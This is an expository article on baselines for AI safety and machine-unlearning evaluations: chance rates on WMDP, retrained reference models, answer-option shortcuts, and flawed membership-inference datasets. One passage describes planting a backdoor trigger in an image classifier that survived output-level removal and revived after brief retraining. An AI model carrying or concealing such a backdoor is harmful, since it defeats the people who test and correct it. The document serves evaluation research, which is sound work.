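# Baselines for Safety and Unlearning Evaluations: Chance Rates, Never-Trained Models and Reference Populations

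## What it means to judge a model against a baseline

A baseline is the score an evaluator compares a model's result with before drawing conclusions from it. Baselines matter a good deal in safety tests and unlearning tests. A safety test measures whether a model has a dangerous ability or habit, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. An unlearning test measures whether a developer has removed the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Developers try to do this because privacy law lets people demand that their data be erased, copyright holders object to the use of their work, and the material is sometimes hazardous.

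Both kinds of test usually produce a score that is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a language model answers 30% of the questions on a virology test correctly. If each question offers four options, guessing would get about 25% right, so there is little to worry about. If the questions require written answers, 30% could be alarming. If a model that never trained on any virology also gets 30%, the test may be measuring general reading skill.

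*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and compares them with thermometers. Temperature readings are comparable because the scale is tied to physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water. Most safety scores have no such reference points, so when a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users encounter half as much harm. A benchmark developer who took part in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) similarly complained that it is generally unclear what a good or bad safety score means, since neither supports a definite conclusion.

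Baselines help establish whether a test score needs explaining and, if it does, whether a given body of training data explains it. They cannot convert that score into an amount of harm in the world.

### Three baselines

The chance rate is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a four-option test. Evaluators use it to check whether a model does any better than guessing. It takes only arithmetic to calculate, but the comparison has to allow for luck, because a guesser rarely scores exactly 25%. On a test of n questions with chance rate p, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(p(1−p)/n). *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) applies this to batches of about 184 questions, where the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points, and sets its threshold for forgetting at 35%, roughly three standard deviations above chance. This threshold is lenient,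 because a model with a little real knowledge and a true accuracy of 32% would usually score below it and pass as a guesser.

A score above chance does not identify the source of the signal. To test whether particular data affected the score, an evaluator needs to compare the model with a counterfactual model, also called a never-trained model, which is trained by the same recipe but without that data.

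Unlearning research divides the full training data D into two parts. The forget set F is the part whose effect someone wants to remove, and the retain set, D \ F, is everything else. The original model is trained on D. An unlearned model is the original model after someone has altered it to remove the effect of F without retraining from scratch. A retrained model is a counterfactual model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining certainly removes the effect of F, but it takes too much compute for a large model, so people look for shortcuts and use the retrained model mostly as a baseline in experiments small enough to make retraining practical.

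*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) did much to establish the idea of judging unlearning by comparison with retraining. Its standard was that training on a data point and then unlearning it should give the same distribution of models as never training on it. Later papers defined this standard formally, with explicit tolerances.

The right score on the forget set is therefore whatever a never-trained model would get, which is often well above zero. Suppose an image classifier labels 90% of new pictures correctly, and the forget set is a random tenth of its training pictures. A model retrained without those pictures will also label about 90% of them correctly, because they are new to it. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves a version of this for random forget sets and concludes that driving up the error on them is not unlearning. Discussing the removal of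 a whole class of images, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) write in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, "Zero is the wrong target." Even a model that never trained on the class can partly pick it out, because it resembles classes that the model did learn. For models that predict quantities, *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the error that remains after exact retraining the "deletion floor", and accuracy after a deletion has meaning only relative to that floor.

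A counterfactual model is only as good a baseline as the match between its training and that of the model being judged. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) continued the training of small open language models, the largest with about 1.7 billion parameters, on made-up facts, some for the forget set and some for the retain set. It trained the matched reference on the same stream of text with only the forget set left out. Because the facts were made up, no other text could have taught them, which is true of few real forget sets.

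A single counterfactual model is still an imperfect baseline because training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, so models trained with different seeds get somewhat different scores. *AI Engram* (2026) handles this by comparing retrained models with one another. Their internal activations do not match perfectly even though they were trained in the same way on the same data, so their similarity to one another is the realistic upper limit on how closely any unlearned model can match a retrained one.

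A reference population is a set of many models trained by one recipe on different known samples, some with a given example and some without. Papers also call these shadow models. In the simplest case, the evaluator needs only models trained without the example, and gets them by retraining several times on the same retain set with different seeds. The evaluator can then check whether a difference is larger than the variation between training runs. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition run on this principle in 2023. Nearly 1,200 teams took a model that predicts age from face photographs and tried to make it forget some of the people in its training data. The organisers scored entries by how hard it was to tell the outputs of many unlearned models from those of many retrained ones.

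Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers from 75 seeds and applied several unlearning methods to each. Common practice is to start from a single trained model. For one method, which always gives the same result from the same starting model, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 455 across training seeds, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. An experimenter with only one starting model could therefore have reported a very different result with another seed. The retrained models, which serve as the baseline, generally varied much less than the unlearned ones.

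### The membership inference game

Researchers have argued over baselines most closely in the study of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data (a member) or not (a non-member). Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought the problem to machine learning and invented shadow models, whose training data they chose themselves. They used these models to train a classifier to distinguish a model's outputs on members from its outputs on non-members, then applied the classifier to a model whose training data they did not know. Against models trained on shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for those built with Google's commercial service and 74% for those built with Amazon's. Membership can reveal private information, such as a patient's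 diagnosis if a hospital trained the model only on people with a certain disease.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set the problem out as a game:

1. A referee draws a training set from some source of data and trains a model on it.
2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads the referee picks a member from the training set, and on tails a fresh non-member from the same source.
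3. The tester receives the example, queries the model, and guesses heads or tails.

With a fair coin, a tester who ignores the model is right half the time, so the chance rate is 50%. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the unlearning version, in which the tester instead queries the unlearned model and heads now means an example from the forget set. If unlearned and retrained models were indistinguishable, no tester could do better than guessing.

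A score near 50% does not show that a model has forgotten the data, because the test may be too weak to detect what remains. Hayes and colleagues found that a simple, common test was right less than 55% of the time against the best unlearning methods they tried on image classifiers. Against the same methods, a stronger test that used a likelihood ratio to set a separate decision rule for each example had an advantage over guessing two to three times as large.

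Even with a skilled tester, 50% accuracy on a membership test is not always the right target. The forget set and the non-members may differ slightly in kind, so a test can beat 50% on a model that never trained on either. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) gives 50% as the ideal accuracy but treats the retrained model's score as the more reliable target.

Testers usually give each example a score, with higher scores meaning "more likely a member". The AUC (area under the curve), one of two standard summaries of how well the scores work, is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member. Suppose four members score 9, 6, 5 and 2, and four non-members score 7, 4, 3 and 1. The member scores higher in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

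The other summary fixes the false-positive rate (FPR) in advance and reports the true-positive rate (TPR). The FPR is the share of non-members that the tester wrongly calls members, and the TPR is the share of members that the tester correctly identifies. At an FPR of 0%, the cut-off must be above 7, so the tester identifies only the member with a score of 9, and the TPR is 25%. At an FPR of 25%, the cut-off can drop to just above 4, and the TPR rises to 75%. Random guessing gives a TPR equal to the FPR on average. Real evaluations fix the FPR at 1% or 0.1%, so they need hundreds or thousands of non-members.

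Average accuracy and the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (FPR) can disagree badly. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. A simple attack on an image classifier reached 60% accuracy, well above chance, but identified no members at an FPR of 0.1%. Whether a test beats chance therefore depends on which chance rate the evaluator uses.

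### The baselines applied to one invented case

In this invented example, a developer has a model that scores 62% on a four-option test about a hazardous subject, and wants to remove the effect of a set of training documents about that subject. Two teams produce unlearned models, A and B. For comparison, the developer also trains five models from scratch without the documents. They score 38, 40, 41, 42 and 44%, with a mean of 41% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

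| Model | Score | Points above chance (25%) | Standard deviations from never-trained mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 37 | +9.4 |
| Never-trained, mean of five | 41% | 16 | 0 |
| Unlearned A | 27% | 2 | −6.3 |
| Unlearned B | 39% | 14 | −0.9 |

Judged by the chance rate, Team A did clearly better, because its model scores close to chance while Team B's still scores well above it. But Team B did better when judged by the never-trained models. These score 41% without the documents, presumably because ordinary biology texts in the retain set, or poorly written wrong options, make some answers easy to get. The documents therefore account for about 21 of the original model's 37 points above chance. Team B removed 23 points, close to that amount, and its model falls within the range of the five never-trained models. Team A removed 35, so its model does worse on the test than a model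 that never trained on the documents. This is called over-unlearning, and anyone who knows how the never-trained models behave could tell that the model had been altered.

With only five never-trained models in the reference population, a sixth would score below all of them one time in six, so A's last place is weak evidence by itself. The gap of 6.3 standard deviations is strong evidence against A only if five runs give a fair idea of the spread. A and B are also single runs, and given the results of Lanyon and colleagues, a careful developer would want each team to repeat its method from several original models.

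Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced something like model A in an experiment. They planted a backdoor in an image classifier, a hidden trigger that makes it give a wrong label, and then tried to remove it knowing only a tenth of the poisoned training images. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8%. Retraining without the known images left it at 76 to 100%, presumably because the other poisoned images were still in the retain set. Judged by output alone, the edit looked far better than retraining, but the trigger was still present in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten more training steps.

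Whether 27% counts as a failure also depends on what the developer promised. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "unlearning" for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set. B meets that definition, but A does not. A developer who promised only that the model would stop answering hazardous questions might reasonably prefer A, provided the knowledge does not come back as easily as the backdoor did.

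## Chance rates on multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge

Unlearning researchers often test for dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), released in March 2024. It has 3,668 questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Subject experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is closely related to weapons work but safe to publish, such as which viral vectors carry genes into cells efficiently. The reasoning is that a model that fails these questions probably cannot help with the related dangerous steps.

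WMDP also supplies documents for unlearning. Its biology forget corpus contains 24,453 research papers, and its retain corpus contains 66,360 papers on general biology. Developers use these corpora as substitutes for the actual forget and retain sets, because a developer working on someone else's model seldom knows exactly what it was trained on.

Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP, and researchers commonly take a score near 25% to mean that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states that the closer accuracy is to 25%, the stronger the unlearning. The starting model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64% on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Seven unlearning methods reduced the biology score to 26–29% and the cybersecurity score to 27–31%.

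*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares twelve methods and describes multiple-choice accuracy as the usual measure of success on WMDP. It calls a low score necessary but not sufficient. NPO, which trains a model to avoid the text in the forget corpus, left a Llama model at 28%, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on that text, left it at 27%. The models also wrote out their answers, and another language model judged whether the correct answer followed from each one. The original model passed on 70% of questions, the RMU model on 16% and the NPO model on 2%. The NPO model did badly partly because it had stopped writing sensibly, and it answered one question by repeating the string "@nate".

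A model without the dangerous knowledge might well not get a low score on WMDP, because of how people wrote the questions and collected the documents. If so, a model doesn't need a low score to count as lacking that knowledge.

### The arithmetic of guessing

By the earlier formula, the standard deviation of a guesser's score, also called the standard error, is 1.2 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions, 1.0 on the cybersecurity questions and 2.1 on the chemistry questions. About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 22.6% and 27.4% on biology.

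By this measure, some scores that look close to random are unlikely to come from guessing. Three of the seven methods Li and colleagues compared left the model with a score of 30 or 31% on cybersecurity, five or six standard errors above chance. But a model that could answer 38 of the biology questions and guessed on the rest would average 27.2%, which is inside the guessing range.

The formula assumes that the model guesses independently on each question. An unlearned model may instead pick the same letter every time. Its score is then the share of questions with that correct answer, and running the test again gives the same number. Fan and colleagues found that NPO pushed the model's preferences for A, B, C and D down to similarly low levels. When the options are nearly tied, small details of the evaluation can decide the answer. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and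 Farquhar, 2025) adds up the weight that a model gives to "A" and "a" before comparing it with the other letters, and reports many cases where this changed the model's answer.

Rescaling converts a score into a rough estimate of how much a model knows. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)c, where c is the chance rate. Solving for k gives:

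k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The rescaled score is the raw score minus chance, divided by one minus chance. Zephyr's 64% on biology becomes 0.39/0.75, or 52%, and a score of 30% becomes about 7%. The formula assumes that knowledge is all or nothing, which it rarely is. A model that can rule out two options on every question, but never knows which of the other two is right, scores 50%. Its rescaled score is 33%, the same as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest.

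A score below chance gives a negative k. It is more likely a sign of knowledge than of especially thorough forgetting, which is how people sometimes interpret it. A model can only do much worse than a guesser if something steers it away from the correct options. On the biology questions, 15% would be eight standard errors below chance. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a score of 14.2 on economics as an example of the strongest forgetting in its comparison. If that is the percentage correct on four-option questions, a tester could rule out whatever the model picks and guess among the other three options. The tester would then score (1 − 0.142)/3, or 28.6%, compared with 25% from guessing without the model.

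Repeated attempts also widen the range of scores that luck can produce. If ten guessers take the biology test, the highest score would average about 26.9%, and with a hundred guessers it would average about 28%. On a test of only 100 questions, those figures rise to about 32% and 36%. This benefits an attacker who tries many prompts and reports the highest score, or a developer who tries many settings and reports the lowest. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes a search over five, six and three values of three training settings, which allows up to 90 combinations. With 90 guessers, the lowest biology score would be about 22%. Real attempts on one model resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller.

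The chance rate rises much faster if the evaluator counts a question as correct when any of several attempts is right. With k independent guesses per four-option question, the chance rate is 1 − (3/4)^k, which is 58% for three attempts and 94% for ten.

### Options that give the answer away

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest option correctly answers 46% of the questions in the biology part of WMDP. Applying this rule requires no knowledge of biology and no language model. It probably works because question writers qualify the correct answer until it is strictly true and put less effort into the wrong ones.

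The ordinary model that O'Brien and colleagues trained for comparison, with no dangerous text removed, scored 52.8%. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, with a 25% chance of being right, it knew about 37% of the answers. If it picked the longest option instead, which is right 46% of the time, it knew only about 13%.

The same pattern weakens the argument that a score below chance indicates dangerous knowledge. If the longest option is correct 46% of the time, the other three share the remaining 54%, or 18% each on average. A model that avoided the longest option and guessed among the rest would score about 18% without knowing any biology.

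Length is only one of the clues to the correct answer. Balepur and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models beat chance on multiple-choice tests even when they see only the answer options, without the question. O'Brien and colleagues repeated this on WMDP's biology questions with three large open models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

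All three models picked the correct option on 405 questions, 32% of the total. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20, and three models with these accuracies would all be right on about 179 if their successes were unrelated. The models must therefore be responding to many of the same clues. One of the 405 questions asks what a certain enzyme does when influenza viruses copy themselves, which is textbook virology, and its correct option is the longest and most technical of the four.

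O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaner versions of the test. For the robust subset, they removed the 405 questions, which left 868. For the cloze version, the evaluator gives the model the question without the options, measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, corrects for answer length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model never sees the options together and cannot compare them, so clues such as relative length are much less useful. Some questions make no sense in this form, for example those with "Both A and C" as an option. OpenAI's o3 model identified 197 of these, and removing them left 1,076.

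Every model that O'Brien and colleagues tested did much worse on the cleaner versions:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained by O'Brien and colleagues | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

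Gemma 3 4B scores eight points higher than the ordinary model on the full test, but the two score about the same on the cloze version. Much of Gemma's lead may therefore come from skill with multiple-choice options, although the cloze format could also miss some real knowledge. Familiarity with the format does have some effect. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their ordinary model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items, from which they had filtered out biology research terms, its robust score rose by about two points.

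The robust subset still contains clues. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly on about 696 of the original questions when it saw only the options. Subtracting the 405 questions excluded from the subset leaves about 291 correct out of 868, or 33.5%, which is nearly six standard errors above chance. The same calculation gives about 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2 32B. So 25% is probably still too low a baseline for a capable model on this subset. Models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without dangerous biology text also score about 34% on it.

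In another experiment, they trained models on biology papers that Claude had rewritten to be false. They expected test scores to fall, but scores often rose. They suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at exploiting clues in the tests. False papers should not have taught the models the correct facts, so a rising score does not always mean a model has learned something dangerous.

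The clearest evidence that answer options can give away the correct answer comes from TOFU, an unlearning test about 200 invented authors. A model can't know the facts about these authors without training on the test's own material, yet Easley and Farquhar found that Gemma 2 9B scored above 63% on the multiple-choice version without that training. One question with six options, where guessing would score 17%, mentions that an author is Chilean and asks how she uses her background in her novels. Only one option describes Chilean themes, and several of the others contain remarks about being incorrect. Easley and Farquhar removed all questions the model could answer this way before measuring unlearning.

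Avoiding these clues while writing a test is easier than removing them later. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 new biology questions, they told it to keep the options similar in length and to try not to make the correct one the longest.

### Harmless questions in a test of dangerous knowledge

Some of the knowledge in WMDP is ordinary, and a developer would want the model to keep it. Easley and Farquhar read a sample of 128 cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test anything dangerous. These included questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which program compresses files. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would still answer such questions correctly.

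They used this to estimate what such a model should score. Gemma 2 9B started at 58% on the cybersecurity test. They assumed that after ideal unlearning it would still get 58% on the 20 harmless questions and would guess on the other 108:

(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 = (27 + 11.6) / 128 ≈ 30%

Easley and Farquhar consider 58% a cautious figure because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model answered all 20 correctly, its expected score would be (27 + 20)/128, or about 37%. They therefore treat roughly 30 to 37% as the target range. By this standard, a model that scores 25% has probably lost some ordinary computing knowledge as well.

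The estimate is rough. With a sample of 128, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be 10 to 23%, which puts the lower figure between 28 and 33% and the upper between 33 and 42%. People would also disagree about which questions are harmless. The calculation assumes exactly 25% accuracy on the other 108 questions, so any clues in their options would raise the target further.

A more awkward problem is that Easley and Farquhar's stopping rule largely fixed their model's final score. They kept training only while accuracy was at least 38%, and the model finished at 37%, the top of the range. They describe this as optimal forgetting, but the match with the range is weak evidence that the method removed the right knowledge.

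### A forget corpus that does not teach the test

People usually interpret WMDP scores by assuming that the model learned the answers from the forget corpus. If it did, removing the corpus's effect should lower the score towards chance. But if the model learned the answers elsewhere, even perfect unlearning of the corpus would leave most of them in place.

Hu and colleagues checked this by searching the forget corpus for the words of at least seven characters in each correct answer. They found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They then read the first five cybersecurity questions with a match, and only one had a real connection to the text. That question is about starting a particular kind of listener in a hacking tool called Empire, and the corpus contains the same command for another kind.

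The other four matches were coincidences. In one, the correct answer mentions a special character in a password, and the matching document, about attacks on phone memory, contains the word "specially". In another, "address" means a location in a program's memory in the question and the address of a network card in the document. In a third, the model has to work out the output of a short program by following the code, and the matching document is about checksums, which wouldn't help it find the answer.

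From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus taught about 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very weak. One fifth of 46.1% is 9.2%, which is below their range. One success in five is also compatible with a true rate from 0.5 to 72%, so the share of questions taught by the corpus could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. The five were also the first matches on the list, not a random sample. The word search could miss connections as well, because a document can teach an answer in different words, and many command names have fewer than seven letters.

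Hu and colleagues had a reason to look for this mismatch, since their own method lowers cybersecurity scores by only about three to five points. But Easley and Farquhar independently found that the cybersecurity documents were poor. Many were copies of pages from the code-sharing site GitHub, with no more than three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. Easley and Farquhar had to turn the documents into questions and answers before using them for unlearning.

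Suppose that the corpus did teach the answers to 10 to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Zephyr scored 45% on the full set. If it also scored 45% on the questions the corpus taught, a version retrained without the corpus would fall to the chance rate of 25% on those and stay the same on the rest. Its overall score would fall by two or three points, to 42 or 43%. Even if Zephyr had known every answer the corpus taught, its score would fall by at most 11 points, to about 34%. RMU reduced Zephyr's score to 27%, well below either figure. Hu and colleagues attribute such large drops to methods that disrupt the model's reasoning about the whole subject, including questions the corpus never taught.

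The mismatch is probably smaller in biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology forget corpus includes the papers the question writers used, although WMDP's makers do not disclose which question came from which paper. Hu and colleagues inspected none of the biology matches, so 92.9% cannot be taken as the share of questions whose answers the corpus contains.

### Why evaluators keep using chance

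Despite these problems, the 25% baseline has advantages that the alternatives lack. It is trivial to calculate, never changes, and is the same for every laboratory and every model. An outsider can apply it to a commercial model without knowing anything about how the model was trained.

The more refined baselines all depend on researchers' choices. Easley and Farquhar's target range depends on which questions they considered harmless and on how well Gemma did before unlearning, so it would differ for another model. O'Brien and colleagues' robust subset depends on which three models they used to find the shortcuts, and using a stronger model might reveal more. A developer who chooses the baseline could pick one that makes its results look better. Easley and Farquhar's 37% would have looked like a partial failure against the 25% chance rate, and readers would at least have asked why.

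Evaluators can keep the fixed 25% chance rate and add two simple checks. The first is to calculate the score from always picking the longest option, which takes a few lines of code and no model. The second is to run the unlearned model on the options without the questions. If it scores 33% without the questions and 34% with them, the questions add little to its score, and the gap between its score and 25% is poor evidence that dangerous knowledge remains.

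## Chance rates in membership inference tests

Running a model on the answer options without the questions shows how much of its score comes from the way people wrote the test. Membership inference needs a similar check, because a tester who can separate members from non-members may be relying on differences between the two groups of texts rather than on anything learned from the model.

In the membership game described earlier, guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. This is the right baseline only if members and non-members are sampled from the same source in the same way. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme example of a developer who puts the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" at the start of every training text and nowhere else. Anyone could then pick out the members almost perfectly without a model.

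The best accuracy a tester can reach in the coin-flip game without consulting the model is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is 0 if every text is equally likely to turn up in either group and 1 if no text could turn up in both. The chance rate is 50% only when d is 0. If d is 0.4, a tester can be right 70% of the time without consulting the model.

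Nobody knows d for real collections of text. Researchers can only train a classifier on the texts and measure its accuracy. If the classifier is 70% accurate, d is at least 0.4, but a better classifier might show that d is higher.

A random guesser's AUC also varies by chance. With m members and n non-members, its standard error is √((m + n + 1)/(12mn)). For 1,000 of each, this is 0.013, so about 95% of random guessers score between 0.475 and 0.525.

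### Non-members from after the cutoff

Researchers who train their own small models can hold back a random part of the data to serve as non-members. This is rarely possible with large language models, because training one costs too much and many developers do not disclose their data. In 2023 two research groups instead took members from sources that developers were known to use. For non-members, they used texts from the same sources that were written after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, so the model could not have trained on them.

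Weijia Shi's group built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events, with pages from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. It also built BookMIA, which contrasts passages from well-known older books with passages from books published in 2023 or later. The group's attack, or method for inferring membership, reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA against a LLaMA model and 0.88 on BookMIA against GPT-3. Matthieu Meeus's group took a similar approach with Project Gutenberg books and arXiv papers, and reported AUCs of 0.86 and 0.68 respectively.

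These results seemed to show that language models leak a lot about their training data, and many researchers adopted the datasets. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least ten new attacks that relied on data of this kind, and found a paper that used it to judge whether unlearning had worked. The survey concludes that the Gutenberg and arXiv datasets, which four of its six authors had built, are both flawed.

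The flaw is a distribution shift, meaning that members and non-members differ in ways unrelated to training. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) first raised the problem. A few months later, the survey and *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), published within a week of each other, measured the size of the shift.

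### Guessing membership without a model

Das and colleagues used three simple methods, none of which consults a model:

- **Date detection** extracts every date in a text and calls the text a member if all of them fall before a chosen threshold. It goes wrong when a recent text mentions only old dates.
- **A bag-of-words classifier** counts the words in a text and ignores their order. Das and colleagues trained it on 80% of the labelled texts and tested it on the other 20%, so it could not succeed by memorising them.
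- **Rare-word selection** looks for phrases of one to five words that are much more common in members than in non-members. It picks the phrase with the best ratio, repeats the search, and then calls any new text with one of the chosen phrases a member. It misses most members but rarely accuses a non-member.

On all eight datasets, one of these methods scored higher than the best published attack, which did have access to a model:

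| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% | Bag of words |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 | Bag of words |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 | Rare words |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 | Bag of words |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% | Date detection |
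| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% | Rare words |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% | Rare character strings |
| Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% | Rare words |

On three of the datasets, the blind method's lead is under one percentage point and may be due to chance. But even if the two methods only tie, the attack's score is no evidence that the model leaked anything, because the text alone is enough to achieve the same score.

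The result for BookMIA is less clear. The dataset has many passages from each book, so a classifier can learn characters' names in training and recognise them in the test. When Das and colleagues kept any author from appearing in both the training and test sets, the blind AUC fell to 0.803, which is still far above 0.5 but below the best attack's 0.880.

Some datasets had a shift between members and non-members even though their makers had tried to prevent one. In the Gutenberg dataset, all the books were first published between 1850 and 1910, but the Project Gutenberg website added the members before February 2019 and the non-members after it. In between, the website changed the standard text at the start of its files, including a link whose ending changed from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues could still identify 16.6% of members at a 1% FPR when they ignored the formatting. Meeus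 and colleagues cut the first and last tenth from every book, and their word-counting classifier still had an AUC of 0.89. The books added later contained fewer racial slurs and fewer old spellings such as "mediæval".

The non-members in LAION-MI are foreign captions translated into English, and texts were selected so that members and non-members looked alike on average. A few members contained Cyrillic letters or unusual spaces that the translation program was unlikely or unable to produce. Such outliers hardly change an average, but a test at a low false positive rate picks them up.

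The narrowest gap was between arXiv papers from February 2023 (members) and March 2023 (non-members). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term for a conference with a deadline that month. Those terms identify non-members, and the terms that identified members were much weaker. Guessing would catch 1% of members at a 1% FPR, so neither 2.5% nor 2.7% is impressive. Meeus and colleagues got a text-only AUC of just 0.534 (standard deviation 0.027) on a similar split. Choosing texts close to the cutoff therefore seems to remove most of the shift, but it works only for sources with plenty of new material every month.

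The survey's classifier also scored above the chance AUC of 0.5 on all six datasets it covered. Its AUC was about 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA, nearly 1 on complete Gutenberg books and 0.69 on arXiv papers. It was 0.60 on ArXivMIA, a set of abstracts, and 0.61 on StackMIA, which comes from question-and-answer websites. The most useful words for classifying WikiMIA were years. For BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were treated differently in the two groups of books.

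### How an attack can beat 0.5 and learn nothing about membership

The attacks in these studies query a model, but they could still be detecting a shift in the texts. Most of them rely on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. They are meant to exploit the fact that models tend to predict their training texts better than others. But a model whose training data ends in 2020 will also be bad at predicting an article about 2023, because the names and topics are new to it. Its loss then partly reflects how recent the text is.

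*Reassessing EMNLP 2024’s Best Paper*, by Maini and Suri in ICLR Blogposts, tested an attack called DC-PDD, which had been proposed in the prize-winning paper at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. DC-PDD adjusts a model's predictions for how common each word is. Maini and Suri kept WikiMIA's recent articles as non-members but replaced the members with older Wikipedia texts. The models had trained on neither group, so a sound attack should have scored 0.5. On three models, DC-PDD scored between 0.64 and 0.69, and a plain loss attack did about as well.

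DC-PDD scored 0.49, 0.54 and 0.60 on the three models when given real members and non-members from a random split. It scored higher on each model when the test data contained no members.

This kind of error could matter in a copyright dispute. Duan and colleagues set the thresholds of four attacks so that each wrongly flagged 1% of recent Wikipedia articles as training data. At the same thresholds, the attacks wrongly flagged between 7.5% and 10.3% of ordinary non-members from the same period as the training data.

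### What happens on randomly split data

Duan and colleagues also tested attacks on the Pile, a public collection of text with an official, randomly held-out test set. They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which trained on the Pile and have up to 12 billion parameters. No kind of text except computer code gave an AUC above 0.6. Across the whole Pile, the loss attack scored 0.513 on the largest model. The best attack, which subtracts the loss of a second model to allow for how difficult each text is, scored 0.558.

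Duan and colleagues describe these results as near random, which fairly describes how useful the attacks are. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, however, the standard error is 0.004, so the score of 0.558 is about 14 standard errors above chance, too far to be luck. Either the attack found a weak sign of membership or the two groups still differed slightly.

One of two proposed explanations for the low scores is that a model sees most texts only about once among billions of others, so each text leaves little trace. This is supported by the finding that attacks did better on models that had trained on the same data several times.

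The other explanation is overlap between non-members and the training data. Duan and colleagues measured the share of each non-member's seven-word sequences (7-grams) that also occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for medical papers from PubMed Central and 76.9% for code from GitHub. The models had therefore trained on parts of many non-members. For Wikipedia articles from August 2023 onwards, the average was only 13.9%, which also shows the shift over time.

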